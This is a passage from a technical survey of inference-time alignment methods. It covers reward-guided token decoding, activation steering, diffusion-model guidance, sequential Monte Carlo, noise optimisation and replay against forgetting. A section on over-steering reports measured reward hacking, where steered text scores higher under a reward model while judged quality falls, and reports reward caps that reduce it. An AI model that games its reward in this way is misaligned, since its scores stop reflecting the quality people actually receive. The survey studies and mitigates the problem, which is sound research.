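| Proxy tuning | Small models' ratios of 0.4, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.27, 0.51, 0.22 |

### Results from other teams

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model they had fine-tuned on preferred answers. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% compared with always choosing the most likely token, and GPT-4 rated its answers as equal or better 64.33% of the time. That figure was only about 55% when ARGS was compared with two common forms of random sampling.

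Two teams have since used ARGS as a baseline for newer methods. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that ARGS raised the average reward for both Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on two sets of prompts. Controlled decoding also helped Qwen, but it gave Llama no meaningful gain, even when the team tried another reward model, twice as much training data and different network designs. They suspect that the network's predictions did not generalize to new prompts. The same reward model steered and scored the answers, so a higher average does not prove that the answers were better.

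Hu and colleagues steered every token of the answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, then graded the answers with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better. Transfer Q*, another method in the comparison, makes its forecast by writing several tokens ahead.

| Model and requests | No steering | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Network trained to predict the final reward at every token | Hu and colleagues' network |
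|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS made answers to harmful requests somewhat safer but made ordinary answers worse, and far worse for Qwen. Both teams were promoting their own methods and may have tuned ARGS less carefully. Still, the results match the theoretical prediction for a reward model that grades unfinished text.

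The last two columns differ only in how the network was trained. When a network is trained to predict the final reward at every token, its predictions become almost constant after the opening words, so they are little help in choosing the next token. Hu and colleagues instead require only that the average prediction over an answer match its final reward. This does not guarantee a correct prediction at each token, so they tested their network by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple." at different points in an answer. Their network gave the nonsense clearly lower values wherever it appeared, while the standard network's predictions changed sharply only when the phrase came first.

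### Internal activations

Activation steering changes the model's activations while it generates. Running it costs little, since the basic operation is adding a list of numbers at one or a few layers. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in the behaviour of interest, such as a helpful and a harmful answer to the same question.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token.
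3. Subtract the average for the unwanted texts from the average for the wanted ones. The result is a direction, d.
4. During generation, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength.

The pairs usually come from people's labels. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) introduces AlignEZ, a method that gets them from the model itself. For each question, the base model describes a helpful assistant and a harmful one, then answers in both roles. AlignEZ discards pairs whose activations are too similar, since a base model does not always follow its role.

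Instead of one average direction, AlignEZ uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which a set of vectors varies. It applies this to the differences between the helpful and harmful answers at each layer. For a new question, it selects some of these directions and edits the five layers where they overlap most with the question's activations. For each selected direction θ, the edit is

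h ← h + α · σ(h·θ) · θ

where h·θ measures how far the activations point along θ. To suppress harmful content, α is −1 and σ passes on positive values but turns negative ones into zero. If θ has length 1, this removes the whole component along θ when it is positive and otherwise leaves it alone. To add helpful content, α is 1 and σ is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps each change between −1 and 1.

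Adila and colleagues compared AlignEZ with two established steering methods, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). They used four base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of task: mathematics and coding, common sense, writing, and resisting jailbreaks. GPT-4 compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. A method counted as improving a case if its answers won more of these comparisons than they lost.

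| Method | Source of contrasting examples | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| AlignEZ | The model's own outputs | 87.5% |
| ITI | Human preference data | 75% |
| CAA | Human preference data | 56.3% |

These percentages correspond to 14, 12 and 9 of the 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. AlignEZ's wins exceeded its losses by 7.2 percentage points on average. Some improvements were tiny. For the smallest Llama model on mathematics and coding, 41.0% of answers got better and 38.4% got worse, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 300.

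AlignEZ also had an advantage in the comparison. ITI and CAA took their directions from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas AlignEZ made new contrasts for each task, such as a creative writer and a dull one. These task-specific contrasts may matter more than its way of editing activations. Even so, a team without preference data loses little by trying AlignEZ. With AlignEZ added, a model tuned on 1% of a preference dataset performed about as well as a model tuned on 25%.

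CAA failed to improve nearly half the cases even with human labels, so a steering direction that works on one model or task needs to be retested on another.

### Choosing when and how strongly to steer

Steering every token takes a lot of computation. If a network as large as the language model scores ten candidates at each step, generation takes about ten times as much. A small scorer needs much less. ARGS with k = 10 took 1.9 times as long as ordinary generation in Khanov and colleagues' test, which used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model and a far smaller reward model.

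Hu and colleagues reduce the cost by steering only where the model is uncertain. Their method, sparse junction steering, measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H(s) = −Σ p(v | s) · log p(v | s)

The entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The method adjusts the probabilities with its reward forecast only when the entropy is above a threshold. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across the tested models, and the best share of steered tokens was usually between 20% and 80%. Harmful requests needed more steering because the models were less certain how to answer them.

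Steering about 20% of tokens matched the quality of best-of-8 with about a quarter of the computation. With Qwen3 1.7B, combining steering with best-of-N matched the quality of best-of-N alone in 10.7 seconds instead of 58.5, but it used about twice as much memory because the scoring network has to be loaded too.

GPT-4o graded a sample of 100 answers for each row below, on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column shows the developer's post-trained version of the same model, without steering.

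| Base model and requests | No steering | Every token | Uncertain tokens only | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

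Steering fewer tokens usually gave about the same quality as steering all of them, so the main benefit is that it takes less computation. The results also depended heavily on the base model. Steered Qwen models matched or exceeded their post-trained versions, while steered Llama fell well short of its post-trained version.

Part of the reason may be that the Qwen base models had already seen a lot of assistant-style text. Hu and colleagues print an unsteered Qwen3 4B answer that begins "As an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Alibaba makes Qwen, so the phrase presumably came from chatbot transcripts in the model's training data. Steering then only has to bring out behaviour the model already has, which is easier than creating it.

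Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens need steering because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, some low-entropy tokens have large effects on later text. In the Great Wall example, the choice between "Yes", "No" and "That" has an entropy of 0.90 with natural logarithms, so a threshold of 1.0 would leave it unsteered even though the rest of the answer depends on it.

Blockwise search does not use token probabilities. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaSearch, which divides the answer into blocks of equal length. For each block, the model writes several candidates, a reward model scores the text so far with each one added, and AdaSearch keeps the best one. It generates more candidates for the early blocks. With a budget of 12, for example, it might try 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four blocks instead of 3 for each. AdaSearch only requires a service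 that can continue a partial answer.

AdaSearch, which uses this schedule, had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of 32 comparisons across eight models and four datasets, with the same sampling budget. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 judged a method's answers better than ordinary ones. For Mistral 7B on school mathematics, it was 77% for AdaSearch and 54% for best-of-30. Trying more candidates early worked better than spreading them evenly, and trying more of them late worked worst.

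That result is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that steering only the opening tokens is not enough for ordinary requests, because AdaSearch still tries several candidates for many of the later blocks. Both results are consistent with early choices mattering most and later ones still mattering.

SDA, from Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, adjusts the strength of steering for each request. It needs no reward model or small aligned model, only an instruction that describes the desired behaviour and a judge:

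1. The model writes a first draft without the instruction, and the judge gives it a score S of up to 100.
2. A formula turns the score into a strength a between 0 and 1: a = 2 / (1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − 1. A perfect draft gives 0, a score of 50 gives 0.46 and a score of 25 gives 0.91.
3. At each token of the final answer, the model computes the log probabilities without the instruction (log p₁) and with it (log p₂). It then uses log p₂ + k · a · (log p₂ − log p₁), where k is a fixed setting.
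4. Where the two distributions differ more, the method also lowers the sampling temperature, which favours the most likely tokens.

Step 3 exaggerates the effect of the instruction, much as CoCA does with a safety prompt. Across eight open models, the share of answers that improved exceeded the share that got worse by 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness, 30 for honesty and 11.5 for harmlessness. These figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 both set the strength of the steering and judged the results. The baseline models also did not receive the instruction, so the comparison does not separate the effect of exaggerating the instruction from that of the instruction itself. Lowering the temperature improved helpfulness but slightly reduced harmlessness.

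### Over-steering and reward caps

Strong steering can force the model into text it would almost never write, and its later predictions then start from that text. This over-steering makes the answer repetitive or incoherent and lowers even the measured reward. Khanov and colleagues found that the reward rose with w up to a point and then declined, and that answers at high w were less relevant to the prompt.

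Repetition is easy to measure, but models differ in how much they repeat without steering. Hu and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 3 base models repeated 17% to 21% of their three-word sequences, compared with 3% to 7% for Qwen3. It is therefore more useful to compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts. In their tests, stronger steering kept lowering entropy, meaning the models became more confident, but quality often levelled off or declined.

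Reward hacking is harder to see, because the text can remain fluent while the reward rises. Wang and colleagues applied ARGS to Qwen3-8B at four strengths and had GPT-4 compare the answers with unsteered ones. They found no reward hacking at the lowest strength (w = 0.5). At higher strengths, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as equal or better fell below 40%.

They then capped the reward for each token at 5 or at 2. Both caps lowered the average reward and improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap of 2, there was no sign of reward hacking at any strength. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, steering can change the relative odds of two tokens by a factor of at most exp(B/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 7 for a cap of 2 and 148 for a cap of 5.

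A plain cap also erases the differences between good answers, because every answer above it gets the same reward. On one set of prompts, the average reward was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with controlled decoding, and 2.96 with controlled decoding and a cap. Adding a cap to ARGS did not lower its average reward, which went from 3.26 to 3.29.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best reward that stays between 0 and B. They prove that, for a fixed β, it gives the maximum reward, B, to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. This threshold equals the steered model's average true reward. In the three-answer example from earlier sections, with β = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is 0.89. Answers B and C get a reward of 2 and answer A gets 0, which raises the average true reward from 0.81 under the ordinary tilt to 0.89.

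The improvement comes from moving further from the original model, which raises the KL divergence from 0.25 to 0.45. The ordinary tilt with a smaller β could reach an average reward of 0.95 at a divergence of about 0.40, so lowering β is more efficient in theory. The threshold may still be useful in practice because real reward models are noisy and step-by-step steering is only approximate.

In the experiments, a smoothed version of the threshold did better than ordinary steering at its best strength. On the prompts above, it raised the average reward to 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding. GPT-4 rated its answers as equal to or better than those from ordinary steering in 59% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, prompts and method. Finding the threshold added about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer.

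A second reward model can help detect reward hacking, but it may disagree with the first only because it has different preferences. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork, a Qwen-based model, disagreed on the order of 40.3% of the answer pairs. They chose the same best answer for only 19.7% of the prompts, while random choices would match for 10%. If steering raises one model's score but not the other's, someone still has to read the answers to find out why.

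## Steering a diffusion model as it generates

A diffusion model typically takes dozens of denoising steps to generate an image, and each step is a chance to steer the model. It revises the whole image at every step, unlike a language model, which cannot change a token it has already generated. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail.

Steering at this level requires control of the sampling loop, which usually means having the model's weights. Many methods also rely on the noise that the sampler adds after each step, because it lets the same unfinished picture develop in several ways. Flow models, a newer relative of diffusion models, follow a fixed path from noise to picture. However, *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) explains that each flow model has a random counterpart with the same distribution at every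 noise level, so these methods work for flow models too.

### The target for each step

The steps are numbered backwards, so x_T is pure noise and x₀ is the finished picture. At each step, the original model samples x_(t−1) from p(x_(t−1) | x_t). The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every path from noise to picture by exp(r(x₀)/β), then rescales the probabilities so they total 1.

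As with tokens in the previous section, the tilt multiplies the probability of reaching an unfinished picture by the average of exp(r(x₀)/β) over all the ways of finishing it. Dividing the result for the path up to x_(t−1) by the result for the path up to x_t gives the rule for a single step:

p*(x_(t−1) | x_t) = p(x_(t−1) | x_t) · exp( V(x_(t−1))/β ) / exp( V(x_t)/β )

where V(x_t) = β · log E_p[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_t ]

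V, the soft value, is a forecast of the final reward. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The soft value is higher than the average reward when the outcome is uncertain. If half the endings have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 2, the average is 1, but with β = 1 the soft value is 1.43. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, treat most steering methods as approximations to this rule. They write α for β, as is common in diffusion papers.

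### Scoring the current guess

As with text, computing V exactly costs too much. The usual shortcut uses the denoising network's current guess at the finished picture. A noisy picture is a mixture,

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1−a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The network estimates the noise, and solving for x₀ gives the guess:

x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1−a) · ε̂ ) / √a

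The method then scores x̂₀ with the reward model and uses the result as V.

This replaces the soft value with the average reward, then replaces the average reward with the reward of the average picture, x̂₀. The second replacement causes the most error early in generation. If half of the possible portraits face left and half face right, x̂₀ is a blur of the two, which the diffusion model would never produce and the reward model was never trained to score.

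In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) checked a small model's predictions of its final output. The model was trained on clusters of points in a plane. Its predictions were accurate near the end of its 100 steps but essentially random at the highest noise levels. The predictions are therefore least reliable early in generation, when the layout is not yet settled.

### Gradient guidance

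If the reward is differentiable, a computer can calculate how a small change to the picture would change the score. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Treating V as a straight line near μ, the tilt shifts the mean and leaves the spread alone:

new mean = μ + (σ²/β) · ∇V

∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest. A common version works like this:

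1. Run the network on x_t to get μ and the guess x̂₀.
2. Score x̂₀, decoding it into pixels first if necessary.
3. Work backwards through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising network to find the gradient of the score.
4. Shift the mean, add the usual noise and continue.

Step 3 adds time and memory use to every denoising step. The earlier form, classifier guidance, trains a classifier on noisy pictures so that it doesn't have to score a guess. This training requires labelled pictures, which a team without the original data would have to find or generate. Reversing the sign of the guidance steers the model away from an unwanted subject but, unlike concept erasure, leaves the subject in the weights.

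Guidance often falls short of the target because it uses a single gradient computed from an unreliable guess, with no check on whether the resulting image is worth continuing to refine.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many partial samples, called particles, side by side and replaces the poor ones with copies of the promising ones. It requires reward scores but no gradients.

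1. Start N pictures from separate random noise.
2. Denoise each by one step.
3. Estimate V for each and give it the weight exp( (V_new − V_old)/β ).
4. Draw N particles from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pictures are finished.

Step 3 uses the change in V because earlier rounds already accounted for the rest of V. If step 2 uses anything other than the original model's step, the weight must also be multiplied by the ratio of the move's probability under the original model to its probability under the method used.

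Take the first resampling of four particles, with equal starting values and β = 0.5:

| Particle | Value | exp(V/β) | Weight | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 9% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.39 | 24% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20.09 | 64% | 2.58 |

The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 2.1, so the four weighted particles are worth roughly two equally weighted ones. Particle 1 disappears 88% of the time, and particle 4 takes all four places 17% of the time. After several rounds of resampling, every picture may come from the same earlier particle, so the final set may be near-duplicates. If the early forecasts were wrong, the best candidate may already be gone, and no later step can recover it.

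One remedy, tempering, multiplies the values by a number that rises from 0 to 1 during generation, so the early, unreliable scores count for less. When that number is one half, the weights in the example become 10%, 17%, 28% and 46%, and the effective sample size rises to 3.1. Many samplers also resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, since drawing with replacement loses particles even when all the weights are equal. The other main remedy is a better proposal, which takes step 2 in a way that already makes good pictures more likely.

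### DAS

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), which combines tempering with gradient proposals. At each step, DAS uses gradient guidance to propose several next pictures, estimates their rewards from the one-step guess, and calculates how probable each was under the original model. It then resamples the pictures based on both reward and probability. If guidance produces a picture that is improbable under the original model, that picture gets less weight, which corrects some of guidance's errors. The proposals need a differentiable reward.

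The team first compared methods on a mixture of normal distributions, where they could calculate the target. Fine-tuning, whether by reinforcement learning or by following the reward's gradient, missed some clusters. Guidance alone achieved too little reward. DAS found every cluster and came closest to the target distribution. The exact optimum of the fine-tuning objective is the same tilted distribution, so fine-tuning missed clusters because training fell short of that optimum, not because it had a different goal.

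With the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS beat all the fine-tuned versions on both target scores, aesthetic quality and human preference. It kept its outputs varied and did not lower scores on rewards it had not optimised. In a separate test with a limited number of reward queries, DAS improved both the target and unseen rewards by up to 20% over the original model.

Kim and colleagues note that SMC traditionally requires thousands of particles, and that tempering makes it practical to use far fewer. Each image still takes several guided runs to generate, whereas a fine-tuned model only has to be trained once.

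### Learned proposals

When good pictures are rare, SMC uses most of its computation on particles it will discard, because the original model moves them before the reward has any influence. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn a look-ahead function that changes the moves themselves. A perfect look-ahead function would equal exp(V/β), which would give all the particles equal weights and make resampling unnecessary.

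Learning this function is unstable when the current sampler is far from the target, since a few paths carry nearly all the weight. The method therefore approaches the target gradually:

1. Generate complete paths with the current sampler and calculate their weights.
2. Raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted paths stay within a set KL divergence of the current ones.
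3. Train the look-ahead function to make the heavily weighted paths more likely, then repeat.

A power of one half would soften the four weights in the example exactly as tempering did. With equal computation at generation time, the method scored higher on its main objectives than other test-time methods, for both image and text diffusion models. Wang and colleagues also report a trade-off between quality and diversity. Unlike plain SMC, the method needs training, and each new reward requires learning a new function.

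*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* works on the starting noise instead. Parallel tempering runs several searches with tilts of different strengths and lets them exchange states, so a search stuck in one region can move to another.

### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Rejection sampling avoids the competition between particles. At each step, it draws a candidate for the next picture from the original model and accepts it with probability exp((V − B)/β), where B is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another. If V is correct, the accepted pictures follow the step rule's distribution exactly.

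The drawback is that the sampler can need many proposals. Suppose the four possible next steps in the SMC example, with values from 0 to 1.5, are equally likely, and the highest possible reward is 3. The sampler then needs about 52 proposals on average for a single step. If we knew that no reward reachable from the current state exceeds 1.5, we could set B to 1.5, and the sampler would need only 2.6.

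Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, train a function to predict such a local limit from the current picture. The predicted limit may be slightly too low, and a setting δ caps how often V exceeds it. In the example, a limit of 1 would cut the average to 1.6 proposals, but the sampler would then accept the two best pictures equally often, giving them shares of 40% each instead of 24% and 64%.

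On a two-dimensional test, the method needed 7 times fewer queries to the model than best-of-N to reach the same alignment, and 12.5 times fewer than ordinary rejection sampling. On LLaDA, a diffusion model for text, it used 20% to 40% fewer queries than best-of-N with a fixed prompt. The LLaDA result is the better guide to realistic use. The reward need not be differentiable, and V and the baseline are both trained on the model's own generations and their scores. Madhow and colleagues describe the required access as black-box, but the user must still be able to sample each intermediate step, which an ordinary image service does not allow.

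### Diffusion Tree Sampling

SMC and best-of-N discard what they learned as soon as a run ends. Diffusion Tree Sampling keeps it in a tree whose branches are alternative denoising steps. Each round has four parts:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down, choosing among the existing branches in proportion to exp(V/β), until reaching a point with room for another branch.
2. **Expansion.** Add one new denoising step from the original model.
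3. **Rollout.** Continue from there to a finished picture, adding the whole path to the tree.
4. **Backup.** Score the picture and update the value of every point on the way back to the root.

The backup assigns each point the soft average of the values of the branches below it. With β = 0.5, a point whose two branches have values of 0 and 1.5 gets 0.5 · log( (1 + 20.09)/2 ), or 1.18, which is much closer to the better branch's value. The method scores finished pictures, so it never relies on the blurred early guess, and the reward need not be differentiable. Jain and colleagues prove that the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. A second version, Diffusion Tree Search, looks for the single best picture.

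In the final version of their paper, Jain and colleagues report that tree sampling matched the image quality of the best competing method with up to 5 times less computation, in tests on small images of digits and everyday objects. Tree search matched best-of-N with half the computation on text-to-image generation and text completion. Their first preprint reported larger savings, up to 10 times for tree sampling and up to 5 times for tree search.

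The tree is specific to one prompt and one reward. It is useful when someone wants many images from the same prompt or is willing to keep searching for a better one, and much less useful when every prompt is new.

### Optimising the initial noise

Some recent image models need only one to four steps, which leaves few places to intervene. If such a model is deterministic, the starting noise z fixes the finished picture G(z), so steering means choosing z. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* proves that multiplying the probability of each z by exp(r(G(z))/β), then rescaling, gives exactly the tilted distribution of pictures. The reward model always scores a finished picture, so the method doesn't have to guess what that picture will be.

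With a differentiable reward, one can repeat the following update, known as Langevin dynamics:

z ← z + h · ( −z + ∇R(z)/β ) + √(2h) · ξ

R(z) is the reward of the picture made from z, h is the step size, and ξ is fresh random noise. The gradient moves z towards a higher reward, −z moves it back towards ordinary noise, and ξ keeps the search from settling on one answer. For small h, the results follow the tilted distribution.

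Following the reward gradient alone can lead to reward hacking. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found that some optimised pictures scored highly but lay outside the range of what the original model produces. This happens partly because the optimiser can easily move the starting noise to lengths the generator was not trained on. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers, and in that many dimensions nearly every random vector has a length within 2 of 128. Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for improbable noise.

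ZeNO, from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, finds a direction from scores alone:

1. Make N variants of the current noise, √0.99 · z + √0.01 · ε, each with its own random ε.
2. Generate and score a picture from each.
3. Multiply each ε by the amount its score is above or below the average, and take the mean. This gives a direction u towards higher reward.
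4. Apply a small random change to z, add a multiple of u, and rescale z to its typical length. Repeat.

On a toy problem with three clusters, the target shares of samples were 14%, 67% and 19%. ZeNO produced 14%, 70% and 16%, while gradient updates produced 41%, 38% and 20% because they tended to move samples towards the nearest cluster. ZeNO also worked for protein design with a reward that is computed by a chain of separate programs and has no available gradient.

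Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, describe three ways this kind of search can fail. A reward such as an object count may be the same for every variant, so the search has no direction to follow. Estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions from a few dozen variants gives a very noisy result. The starting point may also be too far from any good region. Their method, ZeNOVA, begins with large perturbations and shrinks them, updates the direction and length of the initial noise z separately, and occasionally jumps to new random noise. It achieved higher rewards than every other gradient-free method they tested on image and video models.

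In their two-dimensional example, updates that keep the length of z constant, as ZeNO's do, reached only part of the target. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because random vectors vary widely in length in two dimensions but barely vary in 16,384.

Noise search makes a few-step model much slower. In the tests from *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, SD-Turbo made a picture in 0.06 seconds with an average aesthetic score of 6.09. ReNO, which optimises the noise with gradients, took 2.42 seconds and reached 6.52. Best-of-32 took 2.51 seconds and reached 6.57, so using gradients gave no clear advantage here. The paper's own method trains a separate model to supply good noise to the unchanged generator. Once that model was trained, the method reached similar scores with 16 to 205 times less compute per picture than the search methods.

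### Transferring a reward from a small pair of models

The proxy tuning formula for language models has a close equivalent for flow models. A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy picture should change. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* calls its method AlignGraft and uses

new velocity = large model's velocity + w · ( small aligned model's velocity − small original model's velocity )

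at every step, where w sets the strength. The difference between the small models carries the implicit reward, so nobody has to evaluate or differentiate the reward during generation. All three models must share the same compressed representation of pictures, which in practice means the same family.

The team steered the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large using two versions of the 2.5-billion-parameter Medium model. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions.

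| GenEval score | Overall | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, original | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Medium, aligned | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Large, original | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Large, steered | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The aligned Medium model still scored slightly higher overall than the steered Large one, so the reason to steer the larger model is its picture quality. When steered with a different pair, trained on human preferences, the larger model beat the small aligned model on several quality measures. The method also improved a 14-billion-parameter video model using a pair with 1.3 billion parameters, without reducing motion quality.

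If computation is proportional to model size, two runs of the small model add about 63% to the computation for each step in the image test and 19% in the video test, though the paper calls the increase small. Setting the strength w too high causes over-optimisation. Human-preference and composition scores peaked at a strength between 2 and 4, then fell. The formula is exact for a single step from a given noisy picture, but it assumes that the small pair's forecast of the final reward also holds for the large model. *DeRaDiff* avoids that assumption by blending a model with its own aligned version.

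### Which methods need a differentiable reward

Many rewards for images are differentiable, but Uehara and colleagues point out that rewards for designing molecules often are not, because they come from physics simulations or depend on features that have no gradient.

| Method | Differentiable reward? | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Yes | A backward pass at every step |
| SMC with the original model's steps | No | Many partial samples |
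| DAS | Yes | Several partial samples, each with backward passes |
| Trust-region SMC | No | Training a look-ahead function, then several partial samples |
| Learnable Chernoff Baselines | No | Training a forecast and a baseline, then repeated proposals |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | No | Many finished pictures for each prompt |
| Langevin dynamics, ReNO | Yes | Repeated generation with backward passes |
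| ZeNO, ZeNOVA | No | Many finished pictures for each update |
| AlignGraft | Not used during generation | Two runs of a small model at every step |

Any comparison should include best-of-N, because outside toy problems other methods saved only a modest amount of computation over it: tree search saved half, Learnable Chernoff Baselines saved 20% to 40%, and ReNO saved none on SD-Turbo. More elaborate methods make the most sense when good pictures are too rare for best-of-N to find. Teams that expect heavy use can also distil the guided samples into the model's weights, as *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) does.

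### Balancing a whole set of pictures

Some goals apply to a set of images as a whole, such as an even mix of ages among generated faces. A score computed from one image alone cannot capture such a goal.

A reward can produce the target mix if it also uses the model's current proportions. Suppose 90% of a model's pictures of nurses show women and the target is 50%. Setting the reward to β · log(0.5/0.9) for women and β · log(0.5/0.1) for men makes the tilted distribution exactly even. But this requires measuring the proportions again for every prompt and model, and an approximate sampler may still miss the target.

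Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, optimise a batch of pictures together. They add a small adjustment to every denoising step of every picture and minimise

KL( batch's mix of attributes ‖ target mix ) + (ρ/2) · total squared size of the adjustments

The second term limits how far the pictures move from what the original model would have made. The procedure is:

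1. Generate the whole batch from fixed starting noise, with no adjustments at first.
2. Classify the finished pictures and compare their mix with the target.
3. Work backwards through every denoising step to find how each adjustment affected the result.
4. Update the adjustments and generate the batch again, usually 6 to 12 times.

Step 2 uses finished pictures, so it does not rely on the unreliable early guess. The classifier must be differentiable, and the user needs the model's weights. A new target requires no retraining.

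For a model that generates human faces, the team's target was an even mix across all combinations of age, gender and race. The table gives the total variation distance, the share of pictures that would have to change category to match the target. FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Distance from an even mix | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.566 | 46.3 |
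| Gradient guidance on the batch | 0.444 | 127.0 |
| Luan and colleagues' method | 0.112 | 41.3 |

Guidance improved the mix a little but badly damaged the pictures. The new method did far better on both measures, though Luan and colleagues report that it was about 15 times slower than guidance. It also needs a batch large enough to estimate the mix, and the batch must be larger when there are more categories. A service that makes one picture per request therefore could not apply it directly.

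The result also depends on how accurately a classifier labels age, gender and race from a face. If the classifier mislabels some groups more often than others, the method will balance the labels but leave the actual mix uneven. The experiments used models that generate without a prompt, so it is still unclear how well the method works for text-to-image systems.

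## Making stand-in data from the model itself

Steering doesn't change the weights, so turning it off restores the original model. Training on new examples does change them, and the model usually loses some earlier ability. Replay, which mixes earlier training data with the new examples, prevents much of this loss. Someone without the original data can use examples generated by the model instead.

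### Forgetting and replay

A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. Each training step changes them to improve predictions on the current examples, even if this makes other predictions worse. If the training data contain no old examples, nothing corrects those errors.

Marek and colleagues demonstrated this with a 2-million-parameter language model that learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the training with replay. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it, and trained the model on those samples together with examples of the new task. This eliminated the forgetting without storing any old examples.

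Replay adds a second term to the training objective:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · loss on replay data

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. A language model can supply the replay data, since text sampled from it resembles its pretraining corpus. A diffusion model could generate pictures for the same purpose, but the replay experiments below all use language models.

### Why the model's own samples act as a KL penalty

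Let p be the original model, which stays frozen, and q the copy in training. The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ log p(x) ] − E_p[ log q(x) ]

The first term is constant because p is frozen. The second, including its minus sign, is the ordinary next-token loss of q on text sampled from p. Training q with this loss on the original model's samples therefore lowers, on average, the divergence between the two models.

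The section on setting the target used the reverse penalty, KL(q ‖ p), which discourages the new model from producing things the original would not. KL(p ‖ q) discourages it from losing things the original could do. Suppose the three answers A, B and C have their usual probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and training moves all of B's probability to A. KL(q ‖ p) is then only 0.29, but KL(p ‖ q) is infinite because the new model can no longer give B, which the original gave a quarter of the time.

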